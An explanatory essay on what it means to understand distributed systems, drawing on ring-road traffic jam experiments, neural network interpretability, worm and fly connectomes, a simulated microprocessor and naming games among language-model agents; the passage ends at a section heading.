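# Mechanistic explanation, prediction from experience, and what counts as understanding a distributed system

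## What do explanation, prediction and understanding mean for a system of many interacting parts?

A distributed system is one whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts, none of which controls the rest. Brains, ant colonies, streams of traffic and trained neural networks are all examples. The behaviour of the whole system is called its collective behaviour. Someone who has watched a system for years may be able to predict what it will do next. Someone else may be able to explain how the parts produce the collective behaviour. A third person may have a complete list of the parts and be able to do neither. Philosophers, neuroscientists, psychologists and computer scientists have all asked which of these people understands the system, and how anyone could check. A traffic jam that forms on a clear road is a useful first example, because the parts are familiar and researchers have produced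 such jams on purpose.

### A jam with nothing in the way

Drivers often crawl through a jam and find no accident or roadworks at the far end. In the 1990s physicists began to produce jams in mathematical models of roads without any of the bottlenecks, such as tunnels, slip roads or dips, that people commonly assume must cause them. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, tested the prediction with real cars. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round, with a camera in the middle. The cars started at nearly equal distances and at about 30 km/h. They told the drivers to follow the car ahead safely and try to keep up their speed.

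The traffic ran smoothly at first. Then the gaps between cars began to vary, the variations grew, and a picture from three minutes after the smooth start shows a jam of five cars. Cars inside the jam stood still while those outside it were doing about 40 km/h. As cars pulled away from the front of the jam, others arrived at the back, so the jam moved backwards round the ring. Its size stayed the same, and so did its speed of about 20 km/h. Sugiyama and colleagues point out that jams on real highways move backwards at the same speed, which is some reason to think that five cars on a test track and a long queue on a motorway are the same kind of thing.

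Density, the number of cars on a given length of road, is much of the explanation. Speeds always vary slightly. At low density these variations die out, but above a critical density they grow until the smooth flow breaks up. The team had estimated from a model that the critical number for this track was about 20 cars. *Detailed Data of Traffic Jam Experiment* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2007) records no jam with 20 cars and jams with 22 and 23. Some of the same researchers later repeated the test indoors on a 314-metre ring with between 10 and 40 cars (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013, *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*). Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars and jammed from 28 upwards, which puts the critical density between 80 and 90 cars per kilometre. Expressways jam at about 25 cars per kilometre, but cars there go about three times as fast and need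 about three times the distance.

Explaining why the variations grow requires drivers' delayed responses as well as density. Suppose a driver suddenly slows by 5 km/h and the driver behind takes one second to respond. In that second the gap shrinks by about 1.4 metres. To restore the gap, the second driver has to go slower than the first for a time, and then notices late that the first has sped up again. The third driver therefore faces a bigger slowdown than the second did. *Power laws and phase transitions in heterogenous car following with reaction times* (2021) traces this chain through a model in which the seventh car comes so close to the sixth that it has to stop, and the cars behind it stop in turn. *Linearized Theory of Traffic Flow* (2014) gives much the same account. On the 230-metre ring, each car had about 10.5 metres of road, including its own length, so there was little room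 for a late response.

"Delay" can mean the time before a driver reacts or the time the car then takes to reach the new speed. According to the review *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, the instability in most traffic models comes from drivers' overreaction, which many of the models represent by one of these two delays. But in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, Bando, Hasebe and colleagues added an explicit reaction time to a model in which cars already adjust their speed gradually, and found that a small one made almost no difference. So delay is a fair general explanation of the jam, but which delay matters depends on the model.

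*Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) reports that some traffic engineers think a bottleneck lies behind every jam, and that when a jam seems to have no cause, nobody has looked far enough. The ring experiments make it hard to maintain that this is true of every jam, but they are consistent with bottlenecks triggering many of them. Sugiyama and colleagues explain that a bottleneck packs the cars together, which pushes the density past the critical value.

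### Foreseeing the jam and explaining it

A commuter who has driven the same road for ten years may know, without ever having thought about traffic density, that it clogs at twenty to eight, a little earlier in the rain, and hardly ever in the school holidays. She has predictive intuition, the ability, gained from experience of a system, to foresee what it will do without being able to say how it does it. A mechanistic explanation describes how named parts, their activities and their organisation produce a behaviour. In a traffic jam, the parts are cars and drivers, and their activities are following, braking and accelerating. The organisation is a crowded single file in which each driver responds slightly late to the car in front.

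A list of the cars and their drivers is neither of these things. The lists for the 20-car run and the 22-car run differ by two entries, and nothing in them shows that the 22-car run will jam. In the indoor experiment, Tadaki and colleagues worked on two days with one model of car, one track and a pool of 52 students who took turns driving. On the second day speeds became more uneven as the number of cars went up, which is the sign of a jam. On the first day they did not, even with 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extreme caution among the drivers and left most of the first day's data out of their analysis. That choice is open to question, because it means their critical density may hold only for drivers who press on at the target speed. But if they are right about the caution, the list of cars and drivers was nearly the same on both days, and the traffic differed because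 of how the students drove, which the list leaves out.

The explanation also has gaps, since nobody can use it to predict which of the 22 cars will stop first, or whether the jam will come in the third minute or the ninth. In the indoor experiment, sessions with 28 to 30 cars had both free and jammed traffic at the same density. The commuter is a better guide than the explanation to when to leave home on a Tuesday.

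She would be worse at predicting what happens if somebody changes the traffic. An intervention is a deliberate change to part of a system, made to see how the system's behaviour changes. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested an intervention on a 260-metre ring with 21 or 22 cars, one of which could control its own speed. They asked the other drivers to close any gap that opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose, and let the stop-and-go waves run for at least 45 seconds. Then they had the self-controlled car hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic, slowing down only where safety required it. The waves died down. Compared with the wavy traffic, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent and the flow of cars rose by up to 15 per cent. A trained human driver who held a steady speed also damped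 the waves.

We would expect this from the delay account, since a car that does not pass the braking on breaks the chain. But the car has to keep doing this. In the 23-car run that Nakayama and colleagues describe, one slow car dissolved a jam, but the jam soon came back. A single-lane ring also doesn't show what would happen on a multi-lane road, where other drivers could move into the gap a steady car leaves in front of it.

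### What "distributed" means

*Physicists and Traffic Flow*, an article from the American Physical Society, describes a freeway jam as a collective action that no person or agency orchestrates. This is what "no part in charge" means. In the ring experiment, the researchers told the drivers when to start, but nobody told them to form a jam. By contrast, when a company of soldiers halts on command, the halt comes from one member of the company.

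In computing, "distributed system" usually means, more narrowly, separate machines that exchange messages over a network to do a shared job, such as the servers behind a bank's website. The two meanings only partly overlap. A neural network that runs on a single computer is distributed only in the wide sense, while a set of servers all controlled by one machine is distributed only in the computing sense.

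### Neural networks

A neural network is a program that consists of many simple units, which pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the next. While the network processes an input, every unit takes a value, its activation. For a unit that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, a common rule is

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

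where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant. Take weights of 3 and −1 and a constant of 0. Inputs of 0.5 and 2 then give 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and since the rule replaces negative sums with zero, the activation is 0. Raise the first input to 1 and the activation becomes 1. Large networks contain other operations as well, but a great deal of what they do is multiplication and addition of this sort. The activations differ from one input to the next. The weights normally stay as they were at the end of training.

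Developers choose an arrangement of units and a set of examples, start with random weights, and have a training program adjust the weights rather than setting them by hand. The program runs the network on the examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times. A language model is a network trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. It writes an answer by predicting one piece, adding it to the text and predicting again.

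Information in such a network usually takes the form of a distributed representation, in which many units together code one item and each unit helps to code many items. Ten units that are either on or off can code ten items if each item has its own unit, but 1,024 if each pattern across the ten can stand for an item. An observer can then learn rather little from a single unit. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, reports that single neurons seem to respond to several kinds of thing, in both artificial networks and brains. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns of activation that seem to stand for something, and for circuits, which are the connected groups that carry out a task.

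An input is in-distribution if its kind appeared in the network's training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Imagine a network that learned to recognise fish from anglers' photographs. Another angler's photograph is in-distribution, even if the network has never processed that picture before. A photograph of a fish on the seabed is out-of-distribution. A fish on a plate could be either, because the line is seldom sharp. The distinction can matter a good deal when a network relies on something that merely accompanies the fish in its training data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers holding them. A detector of fingers would give the same answers as a detector of fish on anglers' photographs, but not on photographs of fish on the seabed.

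Networks are much easier to intervene on than brains or roads. A researcher can set one activation to zero, leave everything else alone, run the same input again and compare the two outputs. In the small unit above, with the original inputs, changing the second weight from −1 to 0 raises the activation from 0 to 1.5. The researcher can then restore the old value, which leaves the network exactly as it was.

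### The puzzle of trained networks

The developers of a network can read every weight, record every activation, and repeat any run if they keep its settings and random choices (language models often pick their words partly at random). Sharkey and colleagues, some of whom work at the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind, write in a review that no biological system allows this degree of access. They add that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. If someone asks how a language model reached a given answer, its developers can provide all the arithmetic but generally cannot explain how the model did it.

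Large language models are hard to understand partly because of their size. They have many billions of weights, and a person who read one weight a second would need more than thirty years to read a billion. But small networks can also be hard to understand. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that performed modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Its method involved a Fourier transform, which rewrites numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

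A file of weights is thus a little like the list of cars and drivers, except that a computer can run the file and produce the behaviour itself. Anyone with the file can find out what the network does with any input by trying it. But they may still lack a short account of that behaviour, like the one for the jam. If so, it matters whether a trained network has such an account, and whether full knowledge of the parts would lead anyone to it.

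Someone who has used a language model every day for a year is in a similar position to the commuter and can often predict what it will answer. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that definition she does not understand the model, however accurate her predictions are, though the definition may be too strict. There is also the empirical question of how much, if at all, discoveries about a network's internals help people predict its behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs, compared with simply observing it. If they help only a little, researchers have to decide whether to keep seeking complete explanations or settle for predictions that are good enough to act on. Most people who depend on a trained network did not build it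 and will never inspect its weights, so another open question is what an explanation would have to give them.

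## Does knowing every part and connection tell us what the whole will do?

The list of cars and drivers on the ring road left out how people drove, so it was hardly a fair test of what a full description can do. A fairer test needs a system whose parts and connections have been listed individually. Biologists have done this for the nervous system of a small worm and the brain of a fruit fly, and another team has done it for a 1970s computer chip. The circuit that moves a crab's stomach is so small that physiologists have named its cells. In a population of language models, the experimenter decides which models take part and which ones interact. Researchers have compared each of these descriptions with what the system did, and most fell short, for different reasons.

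### The worm's wiring and the worm's signals

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, and the adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons. In 1986, White and colleagues published a map of the connections between these neurons, called a connectome. They made it by cutting worms into very thin slices, photographing the slices under an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from one slice to the next. The map shows chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on another, and gap junctions, where current passes directly between two cells. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) notes that the early map still had a large gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, which runs along the belly. It adds that knowing the wiring is probably necessary for understanding what a nervous system does, but may not be enough.

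Anatomy shows that two neurons are connected, but often not how strongly one affects the other, or whether it excites or inhibits it. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured these effects directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They bred worms in which light could activate any neuron and active neurons glowed more brightly. They held each worm still but awake, stimulated one neuron for up to half a second, recorded the others, and moved on to another neuron 30 seconds later. They recorded from 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each, covering 23,433 pairs of stimulated and recorded neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

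In 1,310 of the pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Directly connected pairs were the most likely to pass, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps in the wiring between the two neurons increased. But a large share of the directly connected pairs passed an equally strict test for having no response.

A signal can also travel between two neurons indirectly, through other neurons, so the number of synapses between them isn't enough to predict the response. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the network. They took the strengths of the connections from the connectome, estimated from gene activity which ones were excitatory and which inhibitory, and made common assumptions about timing. Pairs of neurons with large simulated responses tended to have larger measured responses. But the simulation predicted the sizes of the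 responses less accurately than guessing the average response every time would have (R² was below 0).

To find what was missing, they let a computer choose the strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding connections. The match improved but stayed poor, so wrong guesses about strength were only part of the problem. Neurons also release substances, including small protein-like molecules called neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid and reach cells with which they have no synapse, and a wiring diagram doesn't show this. In 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts this release, the measured signals agreed better with the wiring, though still not well. A neuron called RID is probably the clearest case. It has only a few, weak outgoing connections, yet three types of neuron responded strongly to it when the simulation predicted they would not. In the mutants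 those responses shrank or vanished. A search through the pairs of neurons found 53 that seem to communicate only through these released substances.

Some of the mismatch could come from the simulation's assumptions, as Randi and colleagues acknowledge, but the silent pairs with direct connections and the responses to RID don't depend on the simulation. The worms themselves are a bigger problem, because the genetic changes that made the experiment possible left them crawling at a fifth of normal speed or less, so their signals may differ from those of ordinary worms. The responses also varied a good deal between worms and between trials, and sometimes changed sign. Randi and colleagues attribute this to the worm's state and recent history, and to differences in wiring and gene activity between animals.

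The team also recorded which neurons tended to be active together in other worms, which they did not stimulate. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation did somewhat better, and a model built from the measured responses did best. Stimulating the neurons was therefore more useful than mapping them for predicting their activity.

### One diagram, millions of circuits

Research on the stomachs of crabs and lobsters suggests that predicting what a system will do requires numerical values for its parts and connections as well as a wiring diagram, but that there is no single right set of values.

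A small cluster of neurons drives the muscles of the stomach. Part of this cluster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which groups of neurons fire in bursts in a repeating sequence. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) uses a standard model of this circuit with three cells and seven synapses. All seven synapses are inhibitory, so each active cell quietens the cells it connects to. The model's adjustable parameters are conductances, which measure how easily current flows through a given kind of channel in a cell's membrane or across a synapse.

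Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, kept a diagram of this kind fixed and varied the properties of the cells and the strengths of the synapses. They simulated more than 20 million combinations, and about a fifth produced roughly the right kind of rhythm. About 450,000, or 2 per cent of all the combinations, stayed within the range measured in real lobsters on every feature the team checked. Some of those circuits had almost indistinguishable rhythms but very different conductances.

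Most of these circuits did not produce the rhythm. They all share one wiring diagram, so no one could have predicted from it which ones would. No one could have worked out the conductances from a recording of the rhythm either. The 2 per cent figure would have been different if the researchers had tried a wider or narrower grid of values, so it is not a fact about nature.

Later models can also produce similar activity with widely different parameters. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) describes simulated circuits whose cells all start and stop firing in the same order and with similar timing, although seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94 per cent of the allowed values. There were too few circuits to show how the parameters depend on one another, which matters because the rhythm tolerates only some changes.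 According to *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, which treats a version with 31 parameters, neural systems can withstand certain parameter changes and be very sensitive to others. In the 2025 model, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own conductances. If real circuits are like this, a wiring diagram leaves out the conductances, to which the rhythm is more sensitive.

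Two animals with the same rhythm may therefore differ internally, and the difference can show up later. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) notes that disturbing a circuit, for instance by injecting current, can reveal differences between circuits that had seemed identical. A physiologist who had recorded only the undisturbed rhythm would not have detected these differences.

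### A chip with nothing left to discover

Biologists can reply that they would do better with complete data on real cells. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502 processor, for which the data are complete. The chip was used in the Apple I, and a nearly identical one ran the Atari game console. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) and all the links between them. The resulting simulation could run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as the behaviours of an animal and recorded the state of every transistor during ten seconds of each.

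Neuroscientists often study what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the chip. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each of the three games still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped just one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) A researcher who knew nothing about computers might wrongly conclude that a transistor whose damage stopped only *Donkey Kong* was dedicated to that game.

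No transistor is dedicated to one game. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, performs a simple operation such as adding two numbers, and fetches the next instruction. Its transistors make up the decoders, adders and small stores for numbers, which any program can use. Suppose one game needs a certain instruction before its first picture and the other two don't. Breaking a transistor which that instruction depends on will then stop only that game, and the pattern might look quite different with a fourth game. The 186 results were correct, but they don't show what each transistor is for. Jonas and Kording think the same experiment would have meant more if they had been able to control exactly which instructions the chip was carrying out when they broke something.

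Jonas and Kording's other methods were little better. Some transistors switched on most often at a particular screen brightness, much as some visual neurons respond to particular sights, but none of the five they show is directly related to brightness. They also tested statistically whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict activity in another. The test found some real influences between the chip's modules and missed others. A method that summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns did pick out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but they could recognise these only because they already knew what to look for.

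Studies of artificial neural networks have produced similar disappointments. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) reviews experiments in which the most selective units mattered far less to a network's performance than neuroscientists' attention to such cells would suggest. *Trading places*, an essay in The Transmitter, adds that an intervention can lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part of a network.

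The chip's wiring was still useful. Jonas and Kording say they could not have written their paper without it. Together with a rule for how a transistor behaves, it let them reproduce the games exactly, so in this sense the parts and connections did determine what the whole would do. But the simulation also needed the games' code. The same 3,510 transistors run all three games, and someone who studied only the chip could not have known what happens in any of them.

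How much this tells us about brains is open to dispute. The chip is deterministic and has one type of transistor, while brains are noisy and have hundreds of types of neuron. Jonas and Kording advise caution about generalising from the chip to brains, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, the harder case. Lindsay would rather test the methods on artificial neural networks, partly because their units, like neurons, combine weighted inputs from many others. She also thinks it helps that nobody knows beforehand how a trained network works. With a chip, researchers can reach the right answer because of what they already know and then credit the method.

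### The fly models

The best evidence for how much wiring can predict comes from fruit flies, whose connectomes are much larger than the worm's. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons of the fly's brain and about 50 million synapses. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the simulation identified neurons that respond to taste in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. They also used it to predict which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and confirmed predictions by activating neurons in living flies with light.

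This is a success, and Shiu and colleagues added surprisingly little to the wiring to get it. They used predictions of which transmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits. They gave every neuron the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, the total decays over time, and the neuron fires when the total reaches a threshold. They assumed that neurons are silent until something stimulates them. The only free parameter was the strength per synapse, which they set so that sugar-sensing neurons produced a reasonable response in a motor neuron that moves the mouthparts. The simulation had no neuropeptides or gap junctions.

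Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) took another approach in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They built a network with the wiring of 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that deals with motion. They did not know how quickly each type responds or how strong its synapses are, so they set these values by training the network to detect motion in videos. They never trained it on recordings of neurons, but the activity of its cells agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Training on a task can replace the missing measurements only if the researchers are right about what the circuit does. Decades of research made motion detection a safe choice here, but nobody could name a single task for the whole head of a worm.

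Wiring may have done so much better in the fly partly because the studies tested different things. Shiu and colleagues mostly wanted to know which neurons respond along a path from taste to mouth, whereas Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons throughout the worm's head. The worm simulation also did better on the easier task of predicting which responses would be large. The animals' size may matter too. Randi and colleagues suggest that substances drifting between cells suit a very small animal and might act more slowly or less widely in a larger brain.

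The worm's wiring may also turn out to be more informative than it has been so far. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a core group of the neurons involved in crawling forwards and backwards, stimulates them one at a time, and compares the results with a map of measured responses. Like the fly models, it covers a limited set of neurons whose job is fairly well understood.

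### Groups of language models

In a group of language models, the experimenter chooses which models can interact. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the simplest possible arrangement, in which any agent could meet any other. Each agent was a copy of a language model with its own record of past encounters.

The agents played a naming game. In each encounter, a program picked two agents at random, and each chose a name from the same list, usually of ten letters. If the names matched, both agents gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see both players' choices and the points from its last five encounters. The instructions described a two-player game and did not mention a group, so an agent had a reason to agree with its partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group. Most groups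 had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The team used four models, since overtaken by newer ones: three from Meta's Llama series and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The groups settled on a single name. In three of the four models this took about 15 rounds, where a round has as many encounters as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 agents also settled on one name. They chose some letters much more often than others, and the most common choices differed from model to model.

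The obvious explanation is that individual agents are biased toward certain letters. To test this, the team had agents with an empty memory choose a letter thousands of times and checked whether the choices differed from an even split by more than chance. With the whole alphabet available, agents overwhelmingly picked A, and so did the groups. With ten letters and no A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference, while the two Llama 3 models did. With only Q and M, none of the four models had a significant preference on the first move, but the groups still converged on one letter more often than on the other.

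Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how this came about in Llama 3.1. On the first move, the model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time. After one encounter, it nearly always kept a name that had worked and switched from one that had not, so the two letters stayed about level. On the third move, M rose to 56.3 per cent because of how the model responded to two failures in a row. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, an even-handed agent would go back to Q just as often, but the model did so only 45 per cent of the time. Each small advantage for M then made M more likely to succeed in later encounters, until the whole group used it.

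This makes the result a little less mysterious than the phrase "collective bias" suggests. The single model already had the bias, in the way it responded to certain histories. The usual test of single models did not detect it because the agents were tested with an empty memory, so they had no history to respond to.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares authors with the first study, supports this reading. The researchers worked out how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups without running the model again. The simulations agreed closely with groups of real agents. Across four models and eleven pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened an initial preference, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed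 it. With the pair "her" and "his", single agents of all four models started out nearly alike, but groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

Group size also affected the outcome. A few chance agreements early on can decide the result in a small group, but they average out in a large one. For GPT-4o and the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the groups grew. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" on their own, and their groups reversed this preference only when they had six or more members. For very large groups, an equation that tracks the share of agents with each possible memory predicted the winner without simulating individual encounters. So the researchers could predict what the group would do from complete knowledge of how one agent responds and the rules for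 how agents meet, at least in a game this simple.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the groups do anything new. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models recognise the game from their training data and reproduce what they have read about it. When they showed a model the instructions, it identified a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, respond that every model they asked took the game, every time, to have only two players. They also argue that agents that always repeated their first successful choice would prevent general agreement, because different pairs would have settled on different names.

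The reply is convincing about the bias, since a textbook account of the game gives no reason for M to beat Q. It is less convincing about the conventions, because a model may well have learned from its training data to repeat what works, a possibility granted in the reply. The source of the habit makes little difference to predicting the group, since someone who had tested only first moves would have been wrong about the outcome either way.

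In 2026 a separate team confirmed with other models that groups of agents generally come to share one word. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran groups of up to 150 agents with three small open models. One agent proposed a word, and the other saw its own list of words and answered yes or no. After a yes, both kept only that word, and after a no, the listener added it to its list. The paper's summary says that the groups always came to share one word, but groups of Microsoft's Phi-3, at the setting with the least randomness, still had several words in use when the simulation ended. De Nobili and colleagues were studying how consensus forms, so their results don't confirm the collective bias.

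The Phi-3 groups show how a fact about single agents can mislead. They agreed much sooner at the most random setting than at the least random one, even though their agents accepted a word they already had only about 30 per cent of the time, rather than about 75 per cent. One would expect the opposite from these rates alone. But at the least random setting, each agent had built up a list of some 34 words, and even a fairly high rate of acceptance could not clear these lists within the run.

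In all these games any agent could meet any other. Two more studies from 2026 put the agents on fixed networks, where each one meets only its neighbours. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) has them play with ten names on eight different networks, each with 16 agents and three neighbours per agent. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reuses the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues extracted, which makes much larger populations feasible. It finds that the pattern of connections affects the outcome, even though that pattern was not the source of the bias in the original game.

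### What the wiring diagrams left out

| System | What researchers had to begin with | What they had to add or measure |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | Connections and synapse counts | Strength and sign of connections, signals outside synapses, the animal's state |
| Stomach circuit | Diagram of cells and synapses | Strength of each synapse, electrical properties of each cell |
| 6502 chip | Every transistor and link | How a transistor behaves, the program in memory |
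| Fly brain | Connections and synapse counts | Sign of connections and a rule for firing, plus either a strength per synapse or a task to train on |
| Group of language models | The model's first choices and who meets whom | Its choices after each possible history, the size of the group |

Most of the right-hand column is further information about the parts, which a longer list could include. The failures of wiring diagrams are therefore weak evidence that a system's behaviour goes beyond its parts. They show that a connection on a diagram describes very little of what one part does to another. The fly models did well because their makers filled in the missing properties by assumption or by training, and the prediction in the naming game was correct once researchers had recorded how an agent responds to every history.

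The program, the task and the history of encounters are harder to list as parts, because they come from outside the system or build up while it runs. The chip is the same whichever game is in memory. Two groups of identical agents can settle on different names because chance brought different pairs together in the first few rounds.

A trained neural network resembles the chip more than the worm, since its developers know every weight and no substances drift between the units. If researchers still can't explain how it produces an answer, they can't blame an unrecorded region or an unmeasured chemical, as neuroscientists sometimes do. Lindsay considers this one of the best reasons to study such networks, because it suggests that better recordings of the brain would not be enough to explain it either.

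## Why can fully known parts leave the behaviour of the whole unforeseen?

If missing data can't be the reason trained networks are so hard to explain, there are three other possible reasons. The parts may affect one another so strongly that studying them one at a time helps little. There may be no quicker way to find out what the system will do than to run it. Or any description good enough to reproduce the behaviour may be too long for a person to take in. A system can have any one of these problems without the other two, though people often attribute them all to "complexity".

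### When the parts can't be studied separately

The usual way to understand something complicated is to take it apart, study the pieces and put the results together. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, worked out when this method is reliable. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. Over a short period, each subsystem in such a system behaves almost independently. Over a long period, the other subsystems affect it, but only through their overall state.

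His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between the rooms are good insulators, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, after a few hours the cubicles within each room will be at nearly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a good deal. After several days the whole building will be almost uniform. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building.

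Treating each room as a unit works only because the walls between rooms insulate better than the partitions within them. Suppose four equal cubicles stand in a row, two in room A followed by two in room B. Both cubicles in B are at 20 degrees. In A, the far cubicle is at 30 and the one next to B is at 10, so both rooms average 20. If the wall passes a hundredth as much heat as a partition, A evens out before much heat can cross, and its average moves by less than 0.03 of a degree. If another partition replaces the wall, heat flows from B into the cold cubicle beside it, and A's average rises by about one degree before falling back. If A's two cubicles then swap starting temperatures, its average drops by about one degree instead. Someone who knew only the two rooms' averages could not predict which would happen. They would need to know the temperature of every cubicle, so treating the rooms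 as units would no longer help.

That is easy with four cubicles. But in a large system where the links between groups are as strong as the links within them, we can follow the whole only by following every part. Simon thought we might be largely unable to understand such systems, because the calculations would require more memory or computing ability than we have.

Simon also thought such systems were rare, and he explained why with two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. One has to complete a watch in a single go, and if the telephone rings, the unfinished watch falls to pieces. The other builds stable units of about ten parts, then joins ten units into a larger one, and so on, so an interruption loses him little work. Simon estimated that if there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex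 things that form out of stable units should therefore be much more common than those that don't. But he admitted that the others might seem rare partly because we fail to notice them.

A neural network's training program adjusts all the weights together instead of assembling the network from stable parts in this way. The usual procedure doesn't reward weak links between groups of units. Weakly linked groups may form anyway, but Simon's argument gives no reason to expect them.

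The heat example is also an easy case for near-decomposability, because the flow of heat is proportional to the difference in temperature. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post, notes that non-linearity, where effects are out of proportion to their causes, is a problem for near-decomposability and that Simon's 1962 paper does not discuss it. The ring road shows why non-linearity matters, because each driver responds only to the car in front, yet slight variations in speed still grew into a jam.

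In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, Wimsatt (2006) asks when a whole is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and gives four conditions that a property of the whole has to meet for this to be true.

- It stays the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps some of them for equivalent ones.
- When someone adds or removes parts, only its amount changes.
- It stays the same when someone splits the system up and regroups the parts.
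- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions, and it is the only property in Wimsatt's table that truly does. Volume fails, since salt and water take up less room together than apart. Two lumps of uranium that are harmless apart can start a chain reaction together. Traffic flow on the 230-metre ring fails the second condition, because increasing the number of cars from 20 to 22 produced a jam. Wimsatt adds that the conditions may overlap, so they are better as tests than as a strict definition.

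A property that fails one or more of the conditions is emergent on his account, and so is almost everything interesting about a machine or an animal. Emergent properties can still be predictable. An electronic oscillator consists of a few ordinary components in a closed loop with a voltage source. None of them oscillates alone, yet engineers can deduce the frequency from the components' properties and how they are connected. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, says that most scientists already use "emergent" for properties that depend on how the parts are organised, which is compatible with explaining those properties by the parts.

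A system's behaviour can also seem to be a simple total of its parts' contributions when it is not. Four ideal amplifiers in a row give the same total amplification in any order. Real amplifiers distort very faint or very strong signals, so their order matters, but an engineer who tested them only with medium signals would not discover this.

The components of the oscillator keep their properties when an engineer tests them one by one. Wimsatt, following the biologist Richard Levins, contrasts systems of this kind with evolved ones, whose parts developed together and may not be obviously separable. A trained network resembles both kinds. Anyone can use a single unit's weights to work out what it does, but it is often unclear which groups of units form a component worth studying.

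Strong interactions therefore mean that studying the parts one at a time won't explain the whole. They needn't prevent prediction, because a computer can simulate all the parts together, and a mathematician can sometimes do better than a simulation.

### When nothing is quicker than running the system

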